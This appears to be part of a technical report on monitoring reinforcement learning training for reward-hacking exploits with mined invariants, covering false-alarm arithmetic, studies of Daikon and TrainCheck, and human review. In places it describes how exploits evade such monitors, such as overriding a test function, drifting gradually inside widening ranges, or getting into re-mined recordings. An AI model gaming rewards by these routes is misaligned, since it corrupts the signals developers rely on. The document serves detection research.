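Suppose 100 of the million training episodes contain an exploit and the monitor catches 90 of them. At a 2% false alarm rate, the 999,900 honest episodes produce up to 20,000 false alarms. At that limit, only 90 of about 20,090 alarms are real, or about one in 223.

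A detector that catches 90% of exploits and flags only 2% of honest episodes sounds good, but honest episodes outnumber exploits by 10,000 to one. If *b* is the base rate (the share of episodes that contain an exploit), *d* the share of exploits that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of honest episodes that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

People tend to overlook *b* when they judge an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

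Axelsson then applies the formula to programs that look for break-ins in a computer network's logs. In the example, a small network produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins, each of which affects ten records. Even if a detector catches every break-in, it can raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of break-ins has 58% real alarms. If a detector catches every break-in but raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of its alarms are real.

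False alarms can also make people stop trusting a detector. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most completely lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Two detectors that learn normal behaviour and flag anything unusual, as a mined range does, had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than the example allows. Although these results are more than 25 years old, the same arithmetic still applies.

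In the training example, at least half of the alarms will be real only if the monitor flags at most 90 of the 999,900 honest episodes, or about one in 11,000.

An exploit also becomes more common as an agent learns it. Once 10% of episodes contain it, 83% of the same monitor's alarms are real. The alarms are therefore least reliable when the exploit first appears, which is when stopping it would be most useful. Some exploits may be common from the start. At a rate of 11 in 24, as in Ghosh's key-replacement task, about 97% of this monitor's alarms would be real.

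### Ways to reduce false alarms

The table shows how different changes affect the example. Every row assumes that the monitor still catches 90 exploits, which is optimistic for the changes that make it less sensitive.

| Monitor | False alarms in a million episodes, at most | Share of alarms that are real, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ranges from 10,000 clean episodes | 20,000 | 0.45% |
| 100 ranges from 100,000 clean episodes | 2,000 | 4.3% |
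| 100 ranges from 1,000,000 clean episodes | 200 | 31% |
| 10 ranges from 10,000 clean episodes | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| 100 ranges, each widened after a false alarm | 920 | 8.9% |
| Alarm only if two of 100 independent quantities leave their ranges | 200 | 31% |
| The same, if the quantities are related in the worst possible way | 10,000 | 0.9% |

More recordings reduce false alarms proportionally, but developers would need about 2.2 million clean episodes, more than twice as many as the training run contains, for half of the alarms to be real. Each additional recording also increases the risk of contamination.

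Using fewer ranges reduces false alarms, as using more recordings does. Discarding a range loses nothing if it would never have caught an exploit, but it is hard to know which ranges those are. True structural invariants add no false alarms, so there is no reason to limit their number.

Widening a range after each false alarm reduces later false alarms because new records become rarer over time. After 10,000 episodes, the next episode has a 2/10,001 probability of falling outside a given range, but after a million the probability is about 2/1,000,000. Adding up these probabilities over the training run gives about 2 × ln(101), or 9.2 false alarms per quantity, instead of the 200 expected if the range stayed fixed. However, a reviewer has to judge each alarm correctly, because if they mistake an exploit for legitimate play, the range will widen to allow it.

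Requiring two violations works well only if the two are unrelated. A single quantity leaves its range in 0.02% of honest episodes, so two independent quantities both leave theirs in only 0.000004%. 100 quantities form 4,950 pairs, so about 0.02% of honest episodes would raise a false alarm. But an unusually long episode may also have unusually many moves and an unusually long path. If false violations always come in such pairs, the requirement only halves the number of false alarms. It can also miss exploits, because the wall trick in the coin game might violate only the coin-total invariant.

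### How many mined rules are wrong

The calculation covers limits on numbers, but a miner can also infer a wrong relation or a wrong order of events. Researchers have measured such errors in ordinary software, though not in reinforcement learning environments. Some report the share of mined rules that are wrong, which is different from the share of runs that a monitor wrongly flags.

Suppose a tool mines 100 rules from the coin game and 99 are right. The wrong one is that the agent always picks up the leftmost coin first. Only 1% of the rules are wrong, but if half of honest players start with another coin, half of honest episodes will raise a false alarm. The rule "the score rises by 0 or 1 per step" would be wrong for a version of the game with gold coins, but it would raise no false alarms as long as no level contained one.

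Le Goues and Weimer (2009), in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, mined rules from seven Java programs with 866,000 lines of code. Each rule had the form "after *a*, *b* must follow", such as "after opening a file, close it". The traces were possible paths through the source code, which a tool listed without running the programs. The researchers then checked the mined rules by hand and counted a rule as wrong if a correct program could break it.

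| Miner | Right rules | Wrong rules | Share of rules that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECC, which counts how often *b* follows *a* | 13 | 2,508 | 99% |
| WN, which also looks at mistakes in error-handling code | 68 | 567 | 89% |
| Le Goues and Weimer's normal miner | 49 | 107 | 69% |
| Le Goues and Weimer's precise miner | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The two new miners give more weight to good code than to bad code. They estimate quality from seven signals:

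- how recently and how often programmers have changed the code
- how many of the project's changes its last author made
- whether someone copied it from elsewhere
- how readable it is
- whether the path can actually occur
- how often the path is likely to run
- how many other paths the same method has

If good code follows a rule and bad code breaks it, the rule is probably right and the bad code probably has a bug, but the rule is more likely to be a coincidence if good code breaks it too. For example, one program was supposed to call `doneReading` after `getReadAccess`. The paths that obeyed this rule had an average predicted frequency of 39%, compared with 4% for the paths that broke it. For a false rule from the same program, the average was 31% for the paths that obeyed it and 58% for the paths that broke it.

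The miners compute a weighted sum of these signals and other statistics, and report a rule if the sum passes a cutoff. They learn the weights from rules that people have labelled right or wrong. The normal miner's cutoff balances wrong rules against missed ones. The precise miner's cutoff is chosen only to avoid wrong rules, so that miner reports far fewer.

In *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012), the same researchers extended the test to 12 programs and more than 1.5 million lines of code. The normal miner got 63% of its rules wrong, while the precise miner got 3% wrong, which was again a single rule. The precise miner found only 34% as many correct rules as WN, but those rules were useful, and the code broke them in 53% as many places as it broke WN's correct rules.

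The most useful signal was how often a path was likely to run in the first study, and how much the code had changed in the second. The code author's experience mattered in the second study but made no measurable difference in the first. Weights learned from one set of programs may therefore not suit another.

Most of the improvement came from comparing the traces that obeyed a rule with those that broke it, rather than from choosing better traces. The older WN miner found all of its correct rules from the best 45% of traces, but only two thirds of them from a random 45%. Even so, an average of 85% of the rules mined from high-quality traces were wrong, compared with 89% from random traces.

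The same approach could help environment developers judge a rule that holds in scripts' traces but not in earlier agents' traces. But learning the weights would require a set of environment rules that people had already labelled right or wrong, and no such set seems to exist.

In the newest estimates, Arvan and colleagues found that 76% of Daikon's rules were wrong, as were 18% of the rules from Oca, a language-model tool. Two reviewers judged 50 rules from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them. They agreed on 89 of the 100 rules, and a third person settled the rest. With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be from 63% to 86% for Daikon and from 10% to 31% for Oca. The uncertainty is probably greater than these ranges suggest, because the 100 rules came from only 19 methods.

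The number of wrong rules depends on how many rules a tool reports as well as the share that are wrong. Daikon reported 498,100 rules for the six programs in this comparison, so even a 1% error rate would mean almost 5,000 wrong rules. Oca reported 20,518 rules. The test of how many real bugs each tool exposed doesn't show how many false alarms either would raise, because a rule counted only if it held throughout the tests of the corrected program.

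### How many alarms turn out to be false

*How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) examined the alarms that rules raised in 200 open-source Java projects during about 18,000 hand-written tests and 2.1 million generated ones. Other researchers had written 182 of the rules by hand from the documentation of Java's standard library, and a tool had mined the other 17 from traces. Legunsen and colleagues had selected those 17 from 223 mined rules, dropping the other 206 for faults such as requiring unrelated calls to happen in a fixed order.

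The researchers inspected 652 of the 5,263 violations of hand-written rules and a random 200 of the 1,141 violations of mined rules. They couldn't classify 22 of these. Among the rest, 82.8% of the alarms from hand-written rules and 97.9% of those from mined rules were false. The mined rules led to four real bugs, three of which the hand-written rules had already found.

One hand-written rule required a program going through a list to check whether any items remained before fetching the next one. Of the 154 violations the researchers could classify, 150 were false alarms. Usually the programmer had made sure in some other way that an item was there, such as by testing the length of the list. A similar mined rule did just as badly.

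The monitoring still found 97 different bugs, and developers had fixed 74 of the 95 that the researchers reported. But only 11 of the 182 hand-written rules found any bug, and 119 were never broken. A longer version of the study, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs?*, notes that a rule has to be correct and also describe a mistake that programmers commonly make. Similarly, a correct environment rule is useless for detecting exploits if no exploit breaks it.

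These were popular projects whose tests all passed, so bugs were probably rare, which raises the share of alarms that are false. Although 83% of the alarms were false, the hand-written rules raised alarms in only 69 (41%) of the 170 projects where they exposed no bug.

A newer study of Python had better results. In *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) wrote 73 rules by hand and monitored 290,133 tests in 1,463 projects.

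| Rules | Alarms classified | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java, mined (Legunsen and colleagues) | 190 | 186 | 97.9% |
| Java, hand-written (Legunsen and colleagues) | 640 | 530 | 82.8% |
| Python, hand-written (Shen and colleagues) | 224 | 103 | 46.0% |

The Python figure is probably too favourable. Shen and colleagues don't describe the alarms they inspected as a random sample, and their stated goal was to confirm real bugs. They also counted some minor problems as bugs. Of the 93 problems they reported to developers, 37 were about searching a list where another data structure would be faster. Some false alarms came from a rule that programs should set a random seed to make their runs repeatable, but the flagged programs didn't need this. Others occurred because the monitor missed an event, such as another library opening a file.

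In the Java study, each reviewer spent 4 to 54 minutes on each violation. Even at 4 minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 1,300 hours to inspect the 20,090 alarms in the training example.

Grouping repeated alarms can save much of this work. The hand-written Java tests broke the inspected rules 299,753 times, but only at 533 different places in the code, and Legunsen and colleagues reviewed places rather than individual alarms. In the training example, 100 ranges have 200 limits, so grouping by limit would leave at most 200 groups, averaging about 100 false alarms each. The exploit would still be hard to find, because even if all 90 real alarms came from the same limit and brought its group to about 190 alarms, around 30 other groups would be at least that large by chance.

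A second check can remove many false alarms before anyone reads them. *VSpector* (2026) searches processor designs for places that contradict their written specifications. It found 1,083 possible violations, then audited them and kept 217, of which 148 were real. The audit failed to remove the other 69 because it misread the specification or the design in the same way as the original detector. If the audit discarded no real violations, it removed about 93% of the false ones. An equally good check in the training example would leave about 1,500 false alarms, and 6% of the remaining alarms would be real. To do better, the second check would need to make different mistakes from the first.

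High false alarm rates may not be inevitable. Of 17 earlier mining papers surveyed by Legunsen and colleagues, seven reported the share of false alarms, which ranged from 0% to 73.9%. *Leveraging test generation and specification mining for automated bug detection* (Pradel and Gross, 2012) describes a method designed to raise no false alarms. But most evaluations in the survey used only a few programs, and only two of the papers had reported bugs to the programs' developers.

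### How many runs a detector wrongly flags

For a training run, the most useful figure is the share of honest runs that raise an alarm. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) measures this for Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in new versions of a program, partly by watching for changes in its system calls. The researchers tested Lily 20 times on each of 482 legitimate updates. Some were commits, which are usually small, and others were full releases.

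| Type of update | Updates tested | Updates with at least one false alarm | False alarms per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | 432 | 7 (1.6%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Releases | 50 | 5 (10%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Even a false alarm rate of 0.2% would be too high for rare exploits. In the training example, that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and only 4% of all alarms would be real. Trace2Inv's best rate of 0.28% per transaction would give a similar result if it carried over to episodes.

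Most of Lily's false alarms on commits came from a few large changes. Four updates to PHP, each merging many scattered edits, accounted for 12 of the 17. Another came from a major rewrite of Lua's memory management, which changed its pattern of system calls without adding a backdoor.

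## Legitimate play that breaks an invariant

Legitimate changes like the ones that misled Lily happen throughout a training run, because the algorithm keeps adjusting the agent towards whatever earned more reward than usual. An agent that has just learned something, whether a skill or an exploit, will probably do things that no recorded player did.

### How play changes during training

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes the deep Q-network, an agent trained separately on each of 49 Atari games. The network estimates the total reward that would follow each available action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih and colleagues note that small updates to these estimates can significantly change the agent's behaviour, and therefore the data it collects.

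For example, the network might rate moving left at 5.00 and moving right at 5.01 in some common position. An update that lowers the estimate for moving right by 0.02 will make the agent go left there instead, and everything that follows may be new. Play can therefore change abruptly even though the network changes gradually. Mnih and colleagues keep learning stable by training on a random sample of stored past steps, which smooths over these changes, but a monitor that checks play as it happens doesn't have that smoothing.

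Even steady improvement soon makes a recorded limit useless. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and developers record 10,000 episodes. The highest recorded score will typically be 38 or 39 points above the average. If play stayed the same, only about one honest episode in 10,000 would exceed that score. But if training raises the average by 20 points, about 3% of honest episodes will exceed it. If the average rises by 30 points, about 20% will, and if it rises by 40 points, more than half will.

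### Tunnelling in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a board along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Keras' *Deep Q-Learning for Atari Breakout* explains that the aim is to remove all the bricks without letting the ball past the board. Mnih and colleagues' agent learned what they call the optimal strategy, which is to dig a tunnel around the side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks. The agent's score relative to a professional games tester's was higher in only two of the other 48 games.

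Imagine that developers had mined rules from beginners who return the ball but never dig a tunnel. The wall has six rows of 18 bricks, and bricks in higher rows are worth more points. The recordings might yield these rules:

| Mined rule | Does tunnelling break it? |
| --- | --- |
| The ball never goes above the top row of bricks | Yes |
| The ball breaks at most two bricks between touches of the board | Yes |
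| The ball returns to the board within three seconds | Yes |
| The lowest row loses a brick before the highest row does | Probably not |
| Every third brick broken is in one of the two lowest rows | Yes |
| The final score is at most 60 | Yes |
| The score rises only when a brick disappears, by that brick's value | No |
| Bricks on screen + bricks broken = 108 | No |
| Losing a ball costs exactly one turn | No |

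A single new strategy caused all five rule violations in the episode. A reviewer might well take them as strong evidence of a bug, and requiring two violations before raising an alarm wouldn't prevent the false alarm.

Tunnelling breaks rules that describe how beginners play, whereas the last three rules are about how the game works. One way to sort mined rules is by whether a perfect player could break them without exploiting a bug. A perfect player can beat the highest recorded score, finish faster than the shortest recorded episode and take actions in an unusual order. But even a perfect player should not be able to create a brick, or earn points without breaking one.

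Developers have to ask this question themselves, since they may not be able to answer it from recordings alone. *ClassInvGen* (2025), which describes a tool that uses language models to write invariants for C++ data structures, reports that some of Daikon's wrong rules passed validation on separate unit tests. One such rule was that a list is always sorted, which happened to be true in those tests too. Similarly, all nine Breakout rules would pass if developers set aside some of the beginners' games to check them.

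Some rules that skilled play doesn't break are too trivial to catch an exploit. Of the 40 correct Daikon rules that *ClassInvGen* reviewed, 27 required only that an object exist and remain the same object.

Limits on scores can still catch some exploits. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) tested this in 15 reinforcement learning environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo simulations. One of its detectors flags an episode as a likely exploit when the score is far outside the usual range. Measured against experts' labels on 2,156 episodes, the detector caught 79.8% of the exploits, and 75.1% of its alarms were correct.

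But these figures rest on very few exploits. The experts labelled 21.3% of the episodes as reward hacking, and three other categories account for 89.7% of those. That leaves about 47 episodes for environment exploits and two further categories combined. If the categories don't overlap, the detector wrongly flagged at most about 0.6% of episodes, which would mean up to 6,000 false alarms in a million episodes.

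### Intended surprises and exploits that break no rule

Breakout also has an intended event that breaks a structural rule, which is that bricks on screen plus bricks broken equals 108. When a player clears the whole wall, a second wall of 108 bricks appears, and the total becomes 216. Beginners' games don't show that this can happen, so someone has to know about the second wall to write the rule correctly, as 108 bricks for each wall so far.

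The Q\*bert bug appeared at a similar point, just after the agent finished the first level. In both games, the agent completes something that few recorded players may have completed, and the environment then does something new. The alarms could look much the same, so a developer would need to know the game to tell which event was intended.

Arvan and colleagues give an example from ordinary software in which one rule can flag both a bug and an intended result. A function returns the sum of squared errors for a line fitted to data. Daikon and Oca both inferred that the result is never below zero. This rule exposed a bug in which rounding errors could make the result negative, at about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the function is also documented to return "not a number" (NaN) when there is too little data, and Java evaluates "NaN ≥ 0" as false, so a monitor with this rule would flag the documented result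 too. Oca also produced a version of the rule that allows NaN.

The opposite problem is an exploit that stays within every recorded limit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a coding environment with a deliberate bug that allows this. If the model's answer defines a function with the same name as the environment's test function, the model's version replaces it and the real tests never run. A correct answer and a cheating one can receive the same reward, so no limit on reward can separate them.

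A structural rule could catch this exploit if developers recorded a hash of the test function before the answer runs and again when the environment grades the answer. In clean traces the two hashes would always be equal, and equality is among the simplest relations a tool can infer. The rule would not detect the copied solutions in *Maco-RL*, which do not change the test function. In one of those cases, the model recovered the target code from a parallel source directory and then fixed the import errors, so the later part of the run was real programming work.

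*SemLoc* (2026), a study of tools that help programmers find the faulty line, ran Daikon on the passing tests of 809 faulty programs and then checked the inferred rules on the failing tests. Daikon inferred an average of 78 rules per program, but in 451 programs (56%), no failing test broke any of them. Rules from a language model were much better at locating the fault, with only 3.4 rules per program. That comparison favours the language model because it had seen the failing tests, which a developer looking for unknown exploits would not have. The 56% comes from ordinary programs, so the rate for environment exploits could be quite different.

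### How software testers sort violations

Software testers have a similar problem when a new test breaks a rule mined from earlier tests. *Tool-Assisted Unit Test Selection Based on Operational Violations* (Xie and Notkin, 2003) describes two possible causes. The rule may be too narrow, in which case the new test shows legitimate behaviour that the earlier tests missed, or the program may have a fault.

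Xie and Notkin's method mines rules from a program's existing tests with Daikon, then uses a commercial test generator to search for tests that break them. A developer reads only the tests that break a rule. They evaluated the method on 11 small Java programs, one of them with two sets of tests. A median of 20% of the selected tests revealed a fault. This rose to 68% when they removed the entry rules, which say what must be true when a function starts, because those rules had kept the generator close to what the old tests did. Selecting tests that ran a new branch of the code, a common alternative, gave a median of 0%.

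The 68% is probably too generous. *Eclat* (Pacheco, 2005) reports that most of the errors this method found were illegal inputs, meaning uses the program was never meant to handle. The paper's tool, also called Eclat, tries to separate these from real faults by checking the mined rules when a function starts and when it finishes, then labeling each test by which rules broke. The last column of this table applies the same idea to one step of an environment.

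| Rules broken before the step | Rules broken after it | Eclat's label | Possible meaning in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Normal | Ordinary play, or an exploit that the trace doesn't show |
| No | Yes | Fault | A coin that stays on the map after the agent picks it up |
| Yes | No | New but normal | Tunnelling in Breakout |
| Yes | Yes | Illegal input | Breakout's second wall, or an exploit that starts from an unusual position |

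For one small stack program, Eclat created 806 tests and reported three, two of which revealed real faults. In nine experiments, it created an average of 1,338 tests per run, of which 2.3% revealed faults. It reported an average of five, of which 30% revealed faults. Part of this improvement came from reporting only one test for each combination of broken rules. Before that step, 12% of the tests Eclat labelled as faults revealed real faults.

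Eclat also misses many faults. Pacheco states that it recognises 59% of fault-revealing tests, but the proportions in the thesis's table give about 26%. By the same proportions, Eclat gave 58% of fault-revealing tests one of the two normal labels.

Tests labelled "new but normal" were no more likely to reveal faults than tests that broke no rule. This suggests that a monitor for Breakout can ignore an unusual position as long as the game responds to it correctly. Pacheco also tried marking some templates by hand as less trustworthy and treating violations of their rules only as signs of new behaviour, not of faults. The thesis doesn't say how much this improved the results, but developers could treat range invariants the same way.

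Eclat's "illegal input" label doesn't apply to environments. A Java function can reasonably fail if a programmer misuses it, but an environment has to respond correctly to any action it offers, in any position the agent can reach. Some of the most interesting exploits may begin in strange positions, such as on top of a box in hide-and-seek. A monitor that discarded these cases, as Eclat does, would miss those exploits, so a person should review the cases instead.

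### Who decides

People make many mistakes when they judge mined rules. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, gave each of 30 students in South Korea rules that Daikon had inferred from 1,000 random tests of one of three small Java programs. Each student spent 20 to 25 minutes studying the code and writing five rules of their own, then had 35 to 60 minutes to mark 84 to 127 of Daikon's rules as correct or incorrect.

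To find the right answers, the researchers ran 100,000 more random tests and a second, specially written test program for 24 hours. Three of the researchers then examined every surviving rule. The table shows the average share of rules that students misjudged.

| Program | Correct rules, 11 graduate students | Correct rules, 19 undergraduates | Incorrect rules, 11 graduate students | Incorrect rules, 19 undergraduates |
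| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack | 9.1% | 25.5% | 44.5% | 58.6% |
| Matrix | 24.1% | 31.0% | 26.1% | 39.9% |
| Polynomial | 28.6% | 31.7% | 53.9% | 45.3% |

Daikon produced 85 rules for the stack, of which 55 were correct and 30 were incorrect. At the undergraduates' average rates, a reviewer would keep 41 correct rules and about 18 incorrect ones. This would lower the share of incorrect rules only from 35% to 30% and discard 14 correct rules, any of which might have caught an exploit. At the graduate students' rates, a reviewer would lower the share to 21% and discard five correct rules.

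Staats and colleagues couldn't determine what made a rule hard to judge. Students' grades and experience didn't predict how well they did, and neither did the length of a rule or the size of the program. The few rules that nearly everyone misjudged involved rare events. One concerned a stack whose `top` function returns null when the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that null always means an empty stack, but a user can also put null on the stack and read it back.

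Xie and Notkin reached the opposite verdict in almost the same situation. Their stack returned −1 when it was empty, and the test generator broke the corresponding rule by putting −1 on the stack. They counted this as a new fault if the stack was meant to hold negative numbers. Staats and colleagues had told students to assume that the program was correct, so they counted the rule as wrong. A developer reviewing an alarm can't assume that, because the purpose of the alarm is to find out whether the environment has a bug.

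In another way the developer's job is easier, because an alarm comes with a recording of a case that breaks the rule, while the students had to imagine one from printed code. The study had only three to seven students for each combination of program and university. Its error rates are a reason to be cautious about human review, but they can't be used to predict how often a developer would misjudge an alarm.

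Language models don't reliably detect reward hacks either. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, the best model detected 63% of reward hacks when given runs to compare, and 45% when given one run at a time.

It may be more useful for a reviewer to ask whether the environment's designers wanted to reward what the agent did than to ask what the agent intended. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* notes that an agent might open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. Intent hardly matters for training, because if the bug yields reward, the algorithm will reinforce whatever triggered it.

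### Re-mining as the agent improves

Outdated rules can be replaced by mining new ones from recent play. After an agent learns to tunnel, new recordings would raise the limit on bricks broken per touch of the board, and the false alarms would stop. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* also predicts that detectors in real use will need continuous retraining as behaviour changes.

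Xie and Notkin show how re-mining corrects a rule. One set of tests for their stack led Daikon to infer that `isMember`, which checks whether a number is on the stack, returns true exactly when the stack has one element. A new test looked for a number that wasn't on a one-element stack, and Daikon weakened the rule to "if `isMember` returns true, the stack has one element". Another test found a number on a two-element stack, and Daikon dropped the rule.

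The same procedure can remove a correct rule. Xie and Notkin added every test that broke a rule, including tests that had revealed faults, to the set they used to mine the next rules. The share of selected tests that revealed a fault then fell sharply from round to round.

| Round | Median share revealing a fault, entry rules kept | Median share revealing a fault, entry rules removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
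| 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | No tests selected | 0% |

Part of the fall may have happened because the first round had already found most of the faults. But the faults were still in the programs, and once the recordings contained the faulty behaviour, Daikon could no longer infer any rule that this behaviour broke. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

During training, an exploit could enter the new recordings before anyone noticed, and in the coin game a single episode containing it would remove the rule about the coin total.

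A gradual exploit could get past range invariants even if each update added only a small margin. For example, with Trace2Inv's 20% margin on an agent's score, an exploit that increased the score by slightly less than 20% between updates would never trigger an alarm, and after 13 updates the score could be about ten times as high. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* found that 67% of reward hacking emerged gradually, over 200 episodes or more, while 24% appeared suddenly and 9% came and went.

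Updating the two kinds of rule differently would be safer. Developers could let range invariants update automatically as the agent's play changes, but keep structural invariants fixed until a person has approved a change. They could also leave any episode that breaks a structural invariant out of the new recordings until someone has reviewed it. In Breakout, tunnelling would then only widen some ranges. The first agent to reach the second wall would trigger one review, after which the developers could correct the rule about the brick total.

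Developers can also use re-mining to choose which episodes to review. *Improving test suites via operational abstraction* (Harder, Mellen and Ernst, 2003) describes a method that mines rules with and without a candidate test and keeps the test if the rules differ. Similarly, a training episode that removes a structural invariant would be worth reviewing even if nobody was monitoring that invariant at the time.

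None of this helps with exploits that satisfy every structural invariant, such as code that special-cases the test inputs. Those episodes would go straight into the new recordings, and the ranges would adjust to them. Developers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the mined rules. *MiMo-V2.6*, for instance, describes auditing for reward hacking throughout training, as well as attacking the environments beforehand.

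## Whether invariants carry over from one program to another

Someone who trains an agent in hundreds of environments won't want to record clean play and review mined rules for each one. Suppose the developers of the coin game also build a key game, in which the agent collects three keys and carries them to a locked door. They could reuse the coin game's templates, its finished invariants, or only the general procedure.

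| What they reuse | What happens in the key game | Work that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | "*x* + *y* = *c*" can produce "keys held + keys on the map = 3" | Recording clean play and mining it |
| Finished invariants | "Coins held + coins on the map = 5" refers to coins that don't exist | Working out which rules apply |
| Procedure only | New templates might find rules about the door | Everything, including the choice of templates |

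Reusing finished invariants would save the most work, because nobody would have to record the new environment. It would also avoid one kind of contamination, since an exploit in the key game can't get into recordings of the coin game. Reusing only the templates is less ambitious, but it has already worked for smart contracts. Chen and colleagues fitted the same 23 templates to 42 contracts, although about half of the conditions that auditors had seen were too specific for any general template.

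### How TrainCheck infers rules for neural network training

The best evidence that finished invariants can transfer comes from TrainCheck (Jiang et al., OSDI 2025), which looks for mistakes in programs that train neural networks. These programs run the network on some data, calculate a gradient (how each weight should change to reduce the error), and pass it to an optimizer, which changes the weights. They repeat this cycle many thousands of times. Mistakes in this code often don't cause a crash.

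BLOOM-176B, a large language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs, had such a silent error. The model was too big for one GPU, so the program split most layers across several. It copied a few small layers, called LayerNorm, in full to each GPU, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. The optimizer clipped gradients, or scaled them down when they were too large. A bug in DeepSpeed, the library that supplied the optimizer, made it clip the gradients of the copied layers on the first GPU only. The copies drifted apart, but the usual measures of progress looked normal and nobody noticed for 10 days.

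Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent errors and designed five templates around the relations that such errors often break.

| Template | What it requires | A rule it could express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | Two variables stay equal, even as their values change | Copies of a layer on two GPUs have the same weights |
| EventContain | One event happens during another | The weights change while the optimizer's `step` function runs |
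| APISequence | The program calls certain functions in a fixed order | It clears the old gradients before it computes new ones |
| APIArg | An argument is the same, or different, in every call | Each data-loading process gets a different random seed |
| APIOutput | A function's result meets some condition | An image processor returns as many images as it receives |

Because most of these rules hold only in certain circumstances, much of TrainCheck's processing deals with preconditions. The researchers' slides illustrate this with three records from a training run. The fingerprint is a number computed from the weights, and it changes if they do.

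| Record | Weights | GPU | Fingerprint | Split between GPUs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | LayerNorm | 0 | 411977 | No |
| 2 | LayerNorm | 1 | 411977 | No |
| 3 | Another layer | 1 | 650462 | Yes |

Records 1 and 2 match, so TrainCheck proposes the rule "weights are equal". It then tests every pair. The pair 1 and 2 obeys the rule, while 1 and 3 break it, and so do 2 and 3. Next it lists what is true of the pair that obeys:

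- neither layer is split
- the records come from different GPUs
- both sets of weights are in GPU memory

TrainCheck drops the last condition because it is also true of both pairs that break the rule. The other two conditions together exclude both of those pairs. With the layer's name and the training step added, the invariant is that copies of an unsplit layer on different GPUs have equal weights at the same step.

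A rule can also hold for more than one reason. Large training runs often keep several copies of the whole model and give each one different data, and the weights of those copies should match too, whether or not a layer is split. When no single set of conditions separates the pairs that obey the rule from the pairs that break it, TrainCheck divides the obeying pairs into groups, looks for conditions for each group, and joins those conditions with "or". If this also fails, it discards the rule.

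TrainCheck judges a rule by whether it can find a precondition that explains the exceptions, not by how often the rule holds. In the recordings, "weights are equal" held for only one pair in 39, because the program splits most layers. A miner that selects for common patterns would have dropped that rule. Two unrelated properties of the stored numbers agreed 99% of the time, but TrainCheck rejected the rule that they always agree because it found no such precondition.

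TrainCheck's rules can transfer between programs because they refer to types of object rather than particular objects. A small test version of BLOOM's training program had 104 named sets of weights, which form 5,356 pairs. TrainCheck treats all of them as one type, the PyTorch library's `Parameter`, so the same rule applies to any PyTorch program that meets its precondition. The rule "coins held + coins on the map = 5" would need to be made general in a similar way, perhaps as "things held + things on the map stays constant", before it could apply to keys.

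### How well its invariants transferred

For BLOOM, the researchers needed only two GPUs to mine rules from an official example program that trains a different language model. The example used a different number format, and its optimizer clipped gradients during its update, whereas BLOOM's optimizer clipped them in a separate function. The rules about which functions to call therefore did not transfer, but the rule about equal weights did. When the researchers reproduced the error, clipping began in the second training iteration and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. This is only one case, but it supports Ghosh's choice to check effects in coding sandboxes.

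Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors. Using rules from official examples, TrainCheck caught 18 of them, each within one iteration after the faulty code first took effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close to it in the other 8. Detectors that monitor loss, accuracy and gradients found 2 of the errors, and a checker for data shapes found 1. Only 6 of the 20 came from the earlier collection of 88, so the templates were not simply fitted to the test cases.

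One of the errors was in the code that prepares images for Pixtral, a model that takes both images and text. The code returned only the first image in a batch. The rule that caught this error came from an example for another model, Qwen-VL, whose image processor returned data of the expected shape.

TrainCheck missed an error that made training stop too early, because it doesn't record ordinary Python numbers such as the planned number of steps. It also missed an error in the local variables of the function that saves the model. Many reward calculations consist of ordinary numbers and local variables, so a version of TrainCheck for environments would need to record more.

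The tool also helped find the causes of six new bugs, three of which developers have fixed. The researchers started from problems that users had reported but couldn't explain, so these cases are better evidence that the rules help with diagnosis than that they find unsuspected bugs.

In one of the six, the example was very different from the target. A user's language model had stopped learning because the optimizer was updating an old set of weights. Rules from a single example, a network for graph data, produced 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the real problem. Another 26 were for never calling ReLU, a function the user's model didn't need, and seven were for not matching particular settings from the example, such as a dropout rate of 0.5. These false alarms were easy to dismiss, but the rules behind them resemble a rule that every game must have the coin game's map size.

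To measure false alarms more widely, the researchers collected 63 tutorial programs with no known bugs and sorted them into four groups by task. They mined rules from some programs in each group and checked those rules on others.

| Programs to learn from | False alarm rate in every group |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or 3 | Below 5% |
| 5 or 6 | Below 2% |

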